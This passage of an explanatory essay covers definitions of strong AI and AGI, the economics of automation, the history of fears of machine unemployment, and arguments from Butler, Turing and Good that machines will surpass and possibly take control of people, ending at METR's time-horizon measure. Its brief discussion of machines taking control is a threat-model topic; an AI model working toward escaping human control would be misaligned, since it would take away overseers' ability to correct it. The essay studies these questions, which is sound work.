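# Strong AI: whether to fear or welcome it, and the history of the fear that machines will replace people

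## What strong AI is, and what it would mean to replace people

Strong artificial intelligence, or strong AI, is a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual task a person can. Several companies are trying to build one, usually under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the prospect has revived an old worry that machines will replace people. The worry takes two main forms. The worry about work is that machines might do people's jobs so well and so cheaply that nobody would pay a person to do them. The worry about control is that machines might end up setting the goals and making the decisions that people now make. An argument that settles one often doesn't address the other, so it helps to ask which one a writer has in mind.

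### Two senses of "strong AI"

Strong AI originally meant the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind, so that it understands things and its program explains how people understand them. The philosopher John Searle introduced the term in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) and argued against this view, though he did not object to what he called weak AI, the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind. In his Chinese room argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits locked in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. His answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

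Outside philosophy, "strong AI" usually means general ability at or above the human level, whatever goes on inside the machine. The Law & Liberty essay *Should We Fear Our Machine Overlords?* uses the phrase this way. Most definitions of AGI are similar. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, they judge a system by how well it performs its tasks, not by the process it uses.

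Ability is the sense of strong AI that matters for replacement. Suppose a firm employs a Chinese speaker to answer customers' letters, and something like Searle's room can produce the same answers for less money. Searle's critics replied that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands. Whether they or Searle are right, the firm has a reason to switch, which puts the employee's job at risk. Searle's sense matters later, when people ask whether a world inherited by machines would be worth anything, because the answer may depend on whether the machines have minds.

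### Better than whom?

How capable the machine must be depends on the person it is compared with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires it to match a well-educated adult in both the range and the depth of their abilities. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind require only that it roughly match the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such machine will already be superhuman at many things, since current models are. An earlier scheme, shown as a table in *Defining AI Agents*, rises from the 50th percentile of skilled adults to the 90th, then the 99th, and finally to better than every human. Because this scheme counts only adults who have the relevant skill, a machine at the 50th percentile in translation matches the median person who can translate, and is far ahead of the average person.

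*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions of AGI, of which OpenAI's bears most directly on jobs: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most other definitions cover thinking but not physical skill. In the stepped scheme, physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required, so a strong AI without a robot could design a bathroom but be unable to install it.

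An employer needs a machine only as good as the person it would otherwise hire, so a machine that matches the median translator threatens that translator's job but may hardly affect the best translators. Experts can oversee a mediocre machine because they can catch its mistakes fairly easily, but once a machine is better than every expert, nobody can rely on greater expertise to check its work.

Even then, people working together can do what no individual can, such as run a hospital or develop a branch of physics. Genewein and colleagues therefore set a much higher standard for superintelligence, a machine far beyond the best people in nearly every intellectual task. It would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because better tools let people do more, so the human standard would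 otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could "match" a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

A machine can also outperform people without making them useless. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz described a hypothetical case to Knowable Magazine in which software finds 95 per cent of the nodules on a lung scan and radiologists find 90 per cent. A radiologist will still find some of the nodules the software misses. Out of 100 nodules, it misses five. If those five are no harder for people to spot than the rest, the radiologist will find four or five of them, bringing the combined total close to 100. If they are exactly the ones that people miss too, the radiologist adds nothing. The gain also depends on the radiologist knowing when to overrule the software and when to defer to it.

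Genewein and colleagues describe a stricter standard that captures this, called "human obsolescence", which a machine meets when it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They decided against using it as their definition of superintelligence, partly because the name misleads. They argue that even if people could add no thinking of their own, people would still be needed to direct the machine toward results they find worthwhile. Much of the debate is about whether that is true.

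### Three things a machine might replace

A machine replaces a worker when it does the tasks that someone did for a living. It replaces the person in charge when it makes the decisions and nobody can check or stop it. In a looser sense, it replaces humanity when people are no longer the most capable beings, even if they still hold jobs and positions of authority.

Any of these can happen without the others. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) describes a warehouse system in which software decides where every robot takes its shelf and what every human packer picks up, and points to the item with a laser. The software had taken over a good part of the supervisor's role, but the packers kept their jobs because robots lacked the dexterity to do them. The opposite happens in an office where software drafts every document in place of typists and a manager still approves each one.

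Even if machines surpassed us as a species, they would not necessarily rule us. The physicist Stephen Hawking feared that machines more intelligent than people would take over. The Law & Liberty essay replies that evolution produced the urge to put oneself first and throw off constraints, and that a machine with a different origin need not have it. That reply may be too quick, since a machine could have other reasons to resist control, but it does show that the step from "more capable than us" to "in charge of us" needs an argument.

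### Tasks and jobs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, so a machine can take over one of them without taking over the whole job. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, are the standard example, because reading an image on a screen seems ideal for a computer. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of radiologists at three hospitals, which found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors and sometimes to patients, teaching, and deciding how the next scan should be done.

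If software did all the reading instantly, radiologists would still have the other 64 per cent of their work, but they might not all keep their jobs. If their other duties grow in step with the number of scans, 64 radiologists could do what used to take 100, and the hospital would need the other 36 only if doctors ordered about 56 per cent more scans. Doctors might do so, since faster and cheaper scans are worth ordering in more cases. How strongly buyers respond to a lower price, which economists call the elasticity of demand, can matter as much to employment as what the machine can do.

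The mix of tasks in a job also affects how easily a worker can be replaced. A radiologist who works from home and only reads scans is much easier to replace than the hospital doctors in that study, because the job is much narrower.

Reading scans also gives doctors the skill to check the software's work, a benefit that counting hours doesn't measure. Mousa explains that most radiology software in the United States is approved only as an aid, so a licensed doctor must still read the scan and sign the report. Software approved to work alone has to meet a much higher standard. A hospital could therefore hand over nearly all the labour of reading and keep a doctor to answer for the result, but that doctor would still have to know how to read scans. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) argues, in discussing trainees, that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it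 well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call a machine a substitute when it does a task in place of a worker, and a complement when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. In Autor's example, a labourer on a building site who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less as excavators spread, while one who can drive an excavator gets more done in a day and has a good chance of earning more.

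One machine can be both to the same person. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* works through a model of this by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. It is based on Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of production, named after the cheap rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a job has several tasks, and the value of the output is the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, so one botched task spoils the whole. The quality of each task depends on how many hours the worker spends on it.

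Suppose a worker has eight hours to divide between two tasks, each hour adds one unit of quality to a task, and output is the product of the two qualities. The worker splits the day evenly and produces 4 × 4 = 16. Then a machine takes over one task and does it at quality 3, slightly worse than the worker did. The worker spends all eight hours on the other task, and output rises to 3 × 8 = 24. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, the firm would get less than before only if the machine's quality were below 2. So an inferior machine can make the worker more productive, and usually better paid, by freeing time for the rest of the job.

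If machines do *k* of a job's *n* tasks at quality *θ*, and the worker has *h* hours and adds *a* units of quality per hour, output is *θ*<sup>*k*</sup> × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>. As *k* grows, the worker spends the same *h* hours on fewer tasks. When *k* reaches *n*, machines do every task, so output no longer depends on the worker's hours and the job no longer needs a worker.

The incentive to automate a job's tasks changes as more of them are automated. Imas points out that a firm which automates one task out of twenty still has to pay somebody for the other nineteen, while a firm which automates the last remaining task saves the whole wage. A worker in such a job could become more valuable with each task automated, and then suddenly lose the job. This result comes from a simple model, which assumes that the tasks depend on one another completely and are equally easy to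 automate. Real jobs fit these assumptions only loosely. The model also leaves out the new kinds of work that may appear elsewhere as machines take over old tasks. Economists call the loss of demand for labour the displacement effect, and the gain from new tasks the reinstatement effect.

### Two questions and four answers

Writers on strong AI disagree about whether people will still be needed and whether it would be good or bad if they were not. The answers are independent, so four positions are possible, and each has had defenders.

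Autor thinks people will still be needed. In 2015 he argued that tasks requiring flexibility, judgement and common sense remain very hard to automate, and that automation raises the value of the people who do them. If machines did make labour superfluous, he wrote, the result would be enormous wealth and a bitter fight over it, because most people earn their share of a market economy by selling scarce labour. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) call the future highly uncertain and consider a wider range of outcomes, including the complete obsolescence of human labour.

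Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, comes closest to holding both that people will stay needed and that it would be no disaster if they didn't. In a 1966 passage that Autor quotes, Simon called automation a "bogeyman" and wrote that the world's economic problems were problems of scarcity, "not of intolerable abundance". As long as things are scarce, there is work to do. The phrase "intolerable abundance" reads as a joke about people who feared plenty, though Simon was dismissing an alarm and did not try to describe a good life without work.

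The physicist Anthony Aguirre believes that people could no longer be needed and that this would be a catastrophe to avoid. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), he defines full AGI as AI that does everything the most capable people do, without needing human help or oversight. He concludes that nobody should build it or the superintelligence beyond it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed that machines would outgrow their makers and welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would carry its culture further than biological humans could, while humans, like ageing parents, gradually faded away.

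These four discuss three kinds of replacement. Autor and Simon write about work, not about whether machines will govern. Aguirre is mainly concerned with control, and Moravec writes about one kind of being succeeding another. A person could consistently agree with Simon about jobs and with Aguirre about who should be in charge.

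## Two centuries of fear that machines would take people's work

People have feared losing their work to machines since before the first factories. In 1589 the English inventor William Lee built a frame that knitted stockings and asked Queen Elizabeth I for a patent. She refused, saying it would deprive her subjects of employment and make them beggars. Frey and Osborne (2013) retell the story in *The Future of Employment* and suspect that the queen was passing on the fears of the hosiers' guild, because the machine would have made its members' skills obsolete.

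The fear that machines would take people's work became a regular subject of argument in the late eighteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution began to mechanise one trade after another in Britain. The economists Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) trace this fear from then to the present in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*. They conclude that the predictions of mass unemployment were mostly wrong, but that the workers whom machines did displace suffered badly.

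### The first warnings

In 1772 Thomas Mortimer, an English writer on commerce, wrote that he wished never to see saw mills and stamps, because they would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race" who already had useful work. Sir James Steuart, a leading economist of the generation before Adam Smith, had taken a calmer view in 1767. He would disapprove of a machine only if it left a man idle who had no other way to earn a living. He expected this only when an invention arrived very suddenly, and even then he thought the loss of work would be temporary and the gain in output lasting.

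William Mildmay conceded in 1765 that machines might "destroy the necessity of labour", but argued that Britain had to adopt them because other nations would otherwise outcompete it. The authorities agreed. Frey and Osborne note that Parliament made the destruction of machinery punishable by death in 1769. After rioters in Lancashire attacked cotton machines in 1779, officials declared in a resolution that breaking them would only move the trade to another country.

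Steuart was right that machines would not cause lasting mass unemployment, but the gain he promised was slow to reach workers. The economic historian Charles Feinstein estimated that British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) hardly rose before 1815, nearly fifty years after Steuart wrote. Most economists still adopted his distinction between temporary harm and permanent gain, though David Ricardo, the most eminent of them, conceded in 1821 that machinery could hurt workers as a class.

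### The Luddites and Captain Swing

From 1811 to 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England smashed machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a probably mythical apprentice. "Luddite" now means somebody who hates technology, but Mokyr and colleagues explain that the rioters' grievances differed by region. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers cared more about low wages and how employers ran the trade than about mechanisation. Many of them made their living on knitting frames descended from Lee's. In Lancashire, machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute between industrialists and their employees.

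The Yorkshire rioters were the only ones who clearly set out to slow mechanisation. The croppers there were highly skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, and the new finishing machines did the same job. Parliament had recently repealed a 1551 law that banned one of these machines, the gig mill.

The riots also came during hard times for the whole country. War with Napoleon had disrupted trade, and unemployment and prices were high between 1810 and 1812. The government sent 12,000 men against the Luddites, and the courts hanged some of them and transported others to penal colonies.

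In the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, farm labourers in southern and eastern England broke threshing machines, which separated grain from straw and so took away winter work the labourers had relied on. The riots are named after "Captain Swing", an invented leader whose name the labourers signed on threatening letters. The labourers were as angry about cheap Irish migrant labour as about the machines. They had more success than the Luddites, and Mokyr and colleagues count their protest among the few that slowed mechanisation.

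Mokyr and colleagues find no sign that the machines put large numbers of people out of work for good. They also note that working-class leaders of the time complained about long hours in the mills, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage of work. This evidence is indirect, because weavers could have been idle while mill hands worked long hours, and nobody kept reliable national counts of the unemployed. Even without such counts, though, a large and permanently idle population would have been difficult to miss.

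### What the weavers lost

Handloom weavers worked at home, on their own looms and at their own pace. After 1815, factories quickly wiped out their trade and that of the framework knitters. Factory wages rose, but the real incomes of most home workers and independent craftsmen fell. A weaver could look for a job in a mill, but that meant accepting fixed hours, fines and locked gates, and giving up a skill that had taken years to learn.

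Frey and Osborne stress that nineteenth-century machines mostly replaced skilled people and created work for unskilled ones. They cite an 1899 American government study that compared two ways of making a plough. In a craftsman's shop, two men made one in 11 operations, which took 118 hours of labour. A factory divided the job into 97 tasks among 52 workers and needed only 3.75 hours per plough. The factory offered many jobs, but few of them made much use of a ploughmaker's training.

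Mokyr and colleagues describe the weavers' decline as "by and large a one-generation affair". That was quick for an industry, but it took up the whole working life of the weavers who lived through it. Their children could work in cotton mills or train as engineers and telegraph operators, and after 1840 more families could emigrate to North America. In separate work on Victorian England, Vickers and Ziebarth have suggested that some people whose skills lost their value turned to crime.

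Workers who kept their jobs did not do very well either. Feinstein estimates that British real wages rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4 per cent a year. A labourer born in 1780 would have been 35 before wages began to rise. Historians disagree about the figures. Frey and Osborne cite Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson's estimate that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and Robert Allen's estimate that they stagnated over the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew.

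The historian Hans-Joachim Voth, whom Mokyr and colleagues quote, argues that workers had to work longer and harder, in more dangerous and unhealthy workplaces, for even this modest rise. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mokyr and his co-authors say the case for pessimism about this period is stronger on wages than on unemployment. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with what the new machines had added to production.

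Once living standards were plainly rising, economists lost interest in the question. The American economist Arthur Hadley observed in 1896 that employment had grown conspicuously in the industries where machinery had improved most. But David Wells, another American, reported in 1889 that ordinary people felt their chances of work were getting worse, although he found little evidence that they were right.

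### A surplus of workers in the 1930s

The fear returned in the United States shortly before the Great Depression. In 1927, as unemployment began to rise in cities, Secretary of Labor James Davis asked whether automatic machinery would leave "a state of chronic and increasing unemployment". ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation, quotes him in *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*. The piece collects many such warnings, and ITIF uses it to argue that today's fears are misplaced. It covers failed forecasts in much more detail than the people who lost their jobs.

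During the Depression, Ewan Clague, a labour economist who later became the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, predicted that machines would keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. He wrote in 1935 that the surplus of older workers would in time "be eliminated by age and death". Part of the worry was about farming, where tractors and other machines were helping to drive huge numbers of people into the cities.

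Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, took the opposite view. "Our present unemployment has little to do with machines," she wrote in 1939. She blamed the price system, which she thought was keeping new jobs from appearing. John Maynard Keynes, whose 1930 essay made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous, also thought the problem was temporary.

The problem of Clague's surplus workers did not last until they died. The Second World War brought unemployment down within a few years, even though farms kept using tractors, which fits Lonigan's explanation better than Clague's. But a war is an odd test because it puts millions of people into uniform and arms factories. Economists stopped debating the question without settling it. In the decades after the war, employment was high and real wages rose, but the farm jobs did not come back.

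### The automation scare of the 1960s

Computers and automatic factory equipment raised the next fears of job losses. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1950 he compared the automatic machine to slave labour. He argued that anyone who competed with it would have to accept a slave's terms, and that the resulting unemployment would make the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

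In 1962 President Kennedy told a press conference that the major domestic challenge was to maintain full employment at a time when "automation, of course, is replacing men". Two years later the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, a group of academics, activists and writers, sent President Johnson a memorandum. The committee wrote that "a new era of production has begun", in which industry might soon have no need for a vast pool of workers, and urged the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

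Congress held hearings, and a presidential commission reported in 1966 that it had found no sign that automation was causing lasting mass unemployment. The commission did accept that new machines were displacing particular workers, and it wanted the government to help them. Herbert Simon dismissed automation as a "bogeyman" the same year.

The scare was already fading in the late 1960s as economic growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent, according to an article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed to the boom, so a war again helped to end the debate before it was resolved.

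The warnings increased when unemployment rose again in the following decades. In 1983 the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would gradually displace many people over the next 30 to 40 years and create "massive problems of unemployment and dislocation". In 2022, near the end of that period, American unemployment was 3.7 per cent.

### From the end of work to 47 per cent

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin compared the spread of new technology through the marketplace to a deadly epidemic. He cited with approval a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour force could produce all the goods people wanted. In 2025, thirty years later, farms and factories still employed many times that share.

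Economists had meanwhile begun to worry about which workers would lose out to computers, even if total employment held up. In the late 1980s many thought computers were reducing demand for less educated workers. By the end of the 1990s their attention had moved to middle-wage jobs, such as clerical work, because these often consisted of routines that a programmer could write as rules.

Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that computers were moving beyond routine work. They estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation within "perhaps a decade or two". They had asked which existing jobs machines could do, and did not try to predict how many new jobs would appear or what total employment would be. The figure nevertheless became famous as a forecast that almost half of all jobs would disappear. Their wording contributed to this misreading, because they also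 wrote that most workers in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office support staff, were likely to lose their jobs to computers.

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers began the estimate by judging 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most confident about. They read a description of each one and marked it 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted these marks from nine ratings of each occupation in a US government database, including how much finger dexterity, originality and persuasion it requires.

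The model gives each occupation a score, *f*, and converts it into a probability of computerisation, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*f*</sup>), so a score of zero means a probability of 0.5. Frey and Osborne ran it on 702 occupations and counted a job as high-risk if its probability was above 0.7.

To check the model, they fitted it to half of the 70 occupations, used it to predict the marks of the other half, and repeated this with a hundred random splits. It scored about 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The marks were their own opinions, so the score showed that they had judged the occupations consistently, but only time could show whether their judgments were correct.

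Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that people with the same job title often do different tasks. They used a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, instead of giving every bookkeeper the same risk. The estimated share of jobs that machines could take over fell to 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries, with a range from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria. Even in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, most people did something that is hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face.

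The gap between 47 and 9 per cent is therefore mostly a disagreement about what counts as a job at risk. The lower figure misses cases like the radiologists, where the occupation survives but employers may need fewer people in it. Arntz and colleagues warned against reading even their 9 per cent as a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new jobs appear.

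### How the high-risk jobs have fared

ITIF's *Oops* (2022) points out that the American economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. This is evidence against a jobless future, but it does not refute Frey and Osborne, who had not forecast the total number of jobs. Comparing individual occupations is a better test of their work. By the end of 2021, the number of insurance underwriters, an occupation near the top of the risk ranking, had grown by 16.4 per cent, while the number of recreational therapists, ranked the safest occupation, had fallen by 8.9 per cent. Across occupations, the correlation between risk and job loss was only 0.26, so the risk scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in job loss.

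Evidence from other countries is more favourable to this sort of forecast. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) checked a later OECD estimate that 14 per cent of jobs were at high risk. Between 2012 and 2019, employment across 21 countries grew by 6 per cent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 per cent in the safer half. Countries with more jobs at risk did no worse overall than the rest.

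However, slow growth in jobs at risk of automation may not be new. In *Will AI replace your job?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Wynne and Derr compared each American occupation's growth rate from 2003 to 2013 with its rate over the next ten years. The change in growth was not correlated with Frey and Osborne's risk scores.

These results can all be true. If machines have been taking work from certain occupations for decades, a good risk score will identify the slow-growing ones even if their growth did not slow further after 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article supports this reading. It tracks the occupations that writers on automation most often call doomed and finds no general acceleration of job loss since 1999. Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025) reports the economist David Deming's measurements of how quickly the American mix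 of occupations was changing. The pace had slowed by 1990, well before the years in the 2000s and 2010s that he calls a time of "automation anxiety".

More recent figures seem to fit Frey and Osborne's estimates somewhat better. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) followed 70 of the occupations Frey and Osborne had assessed from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in the high-risk group and 6 per cent in the moderate group, and rose by 8 per cent in the low-risk group. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and the number of switchboard operators by 47 per cent.

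These averages give a tiny occupation the same weight as a huge one. The number of people working as models, a job Frey and Osborne had given a 98 per cent chance of computerisation, more than doubled. Without that occupation, the high-risk group would have shrunk by about 6 per cent, the same as the moderate group. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period, and Broady and colleagues say their comparison cannot prove that automation caused the losses.

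Seven years after the study appeared, Frey told the New Statesman that it was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The ten-year version of its forecast ran out in 2023 without anything like the upheaval that readers of the 47 per cent figure had expected, but the twenty-year version runs to 2033.

### What recurs and what changes

Fear of machines tends to spread when jobs are already scarce. The Luddites rioted during a wartime slump, Clague wrote in the Depression, and Frey and Osborne mentioned the weak job markets that followed the financial crisis of 2008. The pattern has exceptions, such as Rifkin, who published while the American economy was growing. Where it holds, the fear is hard to assess, because workers who lose their jobs in a slump may blame machines when the cause was falling demand, and economists may find it just as hard to tell which was responsible.

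The predictions are also alike. Most forecasters started with existing jobs, considered which ones a machine could do, and expected the losses to come in ten to forty years. None could count the jobs that did not exist yet. An economist in 1820 could see the handlooms going idle but could not have known that a weaver's grandchild might operate a telegraph. In *The Automation Hysteria* (1966), the economist George Terborgh found that people who gave these warnings also assumed that production would soon exceed everything people could want to consume.

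In each period the heaviest losses have fallen on people who had a skill that machines made less valuable and little chance to learn another. In the 1810s they were middle-aged weavers, and in Clague's account they were older workers whom nobody would hire again. The OECD found that 74 per cent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations in 2012, against 13 per cent of the highly educated. Job tenure also fell more in riskier occupations, particularly among older workers. The gains often went to other people, whether consumers, factory owners or the next generation. A country's average can therefore look good even if the people who lost their trades never recovered.

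The kind of work under threat has changed. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity, and early computers replaced routine clerical work. Mokyr and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that the old machines could not reason, read or make snap decisions, and that future ones might. They called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different, but judged permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely.

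Frey and Osborne had expected originality and social skill to be automated last. They gave roofers a 90 per cent chance of computerisation and writers about 4 per cent. Broady and colleagues compared those scores with a measure of how well Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, can help with the work of each occupation, based on conversations from 2024. Writers rank near the top on that measure and roofers near the bottom. Even so, the United States had about 5 per cent more roofers and about 4 per cent more writers in 2024 than in 2019.

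## The view that machines will surpass people, from Samuel Butler to today

Most people who feared for their work over the last two centuries feared a particular machine, such as a gig mill or an office computer. A few writers made a broader claim, that machines would one day outdo people at everything, including thinking. The English writer Samuel Butler made this claim in 1863. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good gave it a firmer basis in the 1950s and 1960s, and in the past two years researchers have begun to test some steps of the argument.

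### Butler's successors

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he sent a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* described machines as a new kingdom of life that had descended from the lever, much as animals had descended from simpler creatures. In his account, usefulness to people took the place of natural selection, because people kept and improved the machines that served them. Butler thought machines were advancing far faster than animals or plants ever had. Inventors were also giving them more and more power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that people were creating their own successors.

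Butler expected machines to succeed people and to treat them as people treat horses and dogs. He thought the machines would treat people well on the whole, because they needed people to build, feed and repair them. This protection would last only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". Butler thought that day was very remote, but he pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines, and that people had an interest in taking this further.

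Butler ended his letter by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately, and said that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke, and its comparison with evolution is loose, since people decide which machines to build. But Butler had noticed that a long series of sensible choices could leave people unable to do without machines. He also saw that people's safety depended on machines being unable to make more machines by themselves.

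### Turing on jobs and control

Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. He attacked the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them, and proposed building a machine that learns from experience and then teaching it somewhat like a child.

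Turing then assumed that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. He said that intellectuals would resist them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand the machines and keep up with them. He still expected the machines to surpass people before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He told his listeners to expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel Butler developed from his letter.

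So Turing was reassuring about work but alarming about control. His reassurance is rather weak, because the intellectuals he imagined would be studying the machines, not supervising them, and he gave no reason why anybody would pay them to do it. In another passage from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered a milder outcome, in which people could keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

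### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that machines would not stop improving once they matched people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design one better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

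Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers often quote him without this condition, though Vernor Vinge's *The coming technological singularity* includes it. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

His argument shows that a machine could improve on itself if a better design exists and the machine can find it, but not that the improvements would keep accelerating. Suppose the first round of redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 points. If *r* is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

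The time each round takes also matters. If every round adds 10 points but takes half as long as the one before, the growth is explosive even though *r* is only 1. In practice, each improvement makes the designer better but may also leave harder problems for the next round. When Good wrote "unquestionably", he assumed that the first effect would outweigh the second.

### The modern argument

Today's case for thinking that machines will surpass people combines Good's reasoning with Turing's proposal for a machine that learns. It has four premises:

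1. Nothing in physics makes human ability the upper limit.
2. A machine that learns can do things that its makers cannot do.
3. AI already does some of the work of building better AI, and its share is growing.
4. A machine with general ability can learn the new jobs that automation creates, as well as the old ones.

The premises about physics and learning imply that machines could surpass people, and the use of AI to build AI suggests that this might happen quickly. The premise about new jobs concerns employment. In the past, workers whose trades disappeared, or at least their children, could move to work that machines could not do. If a machine could learn that work too, they might have no other jobs to move to.

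Few people dispute that physics allows machines to surpass people at every kind of thinking. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull and exchanges ideas mostly through speech and writing. Engineers can give a machine far more power, copy it exactly and run thousands of copies at once. Computers have been better than the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016. These games are narrow, and success at them doesn't show that anyone knows how to build a machine that is better than people at everything. But physics would rule out such a machine only if people were already at the limit of what is possible in some kind of thinking, and nobody has found a reason to believe that.

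### Learning past the makers

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer and objected that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do. The usual answer is machine learning, in which engineers design a training process and the machine adjusts itself over a huge number of examples or attempts until it does well, often in ways that the engineers could not have written down. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that succeed, so a machine can practise on problems that its trainers can't solve, as long as a computer can check the answers.

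The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most striking result so far. The hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. A known formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. Riemann's hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*, so for a trillion the error is at most a few million. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

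On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof is 17 million lines long, which is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

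Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could have told Claude how to do it, but Claude did not work alone. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This fits the view of Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, who argue in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (2026) that as systems learn more, the human contribution moves elsewhere rather than shrinking, mostly to places where nobody measures it. In this case it moved to choosing the problem and the line of attack. Whether machines will take over those choices too is an open question that one proof can't settle.

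The premise about learning is well supported where a computer can check the result, but less so elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when somebody chooses a new research direction.

### How long a task a model can complete

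METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to the results. The model's estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, 80 per cent of those that take just under seven, and 20 per cent of those that take 108.

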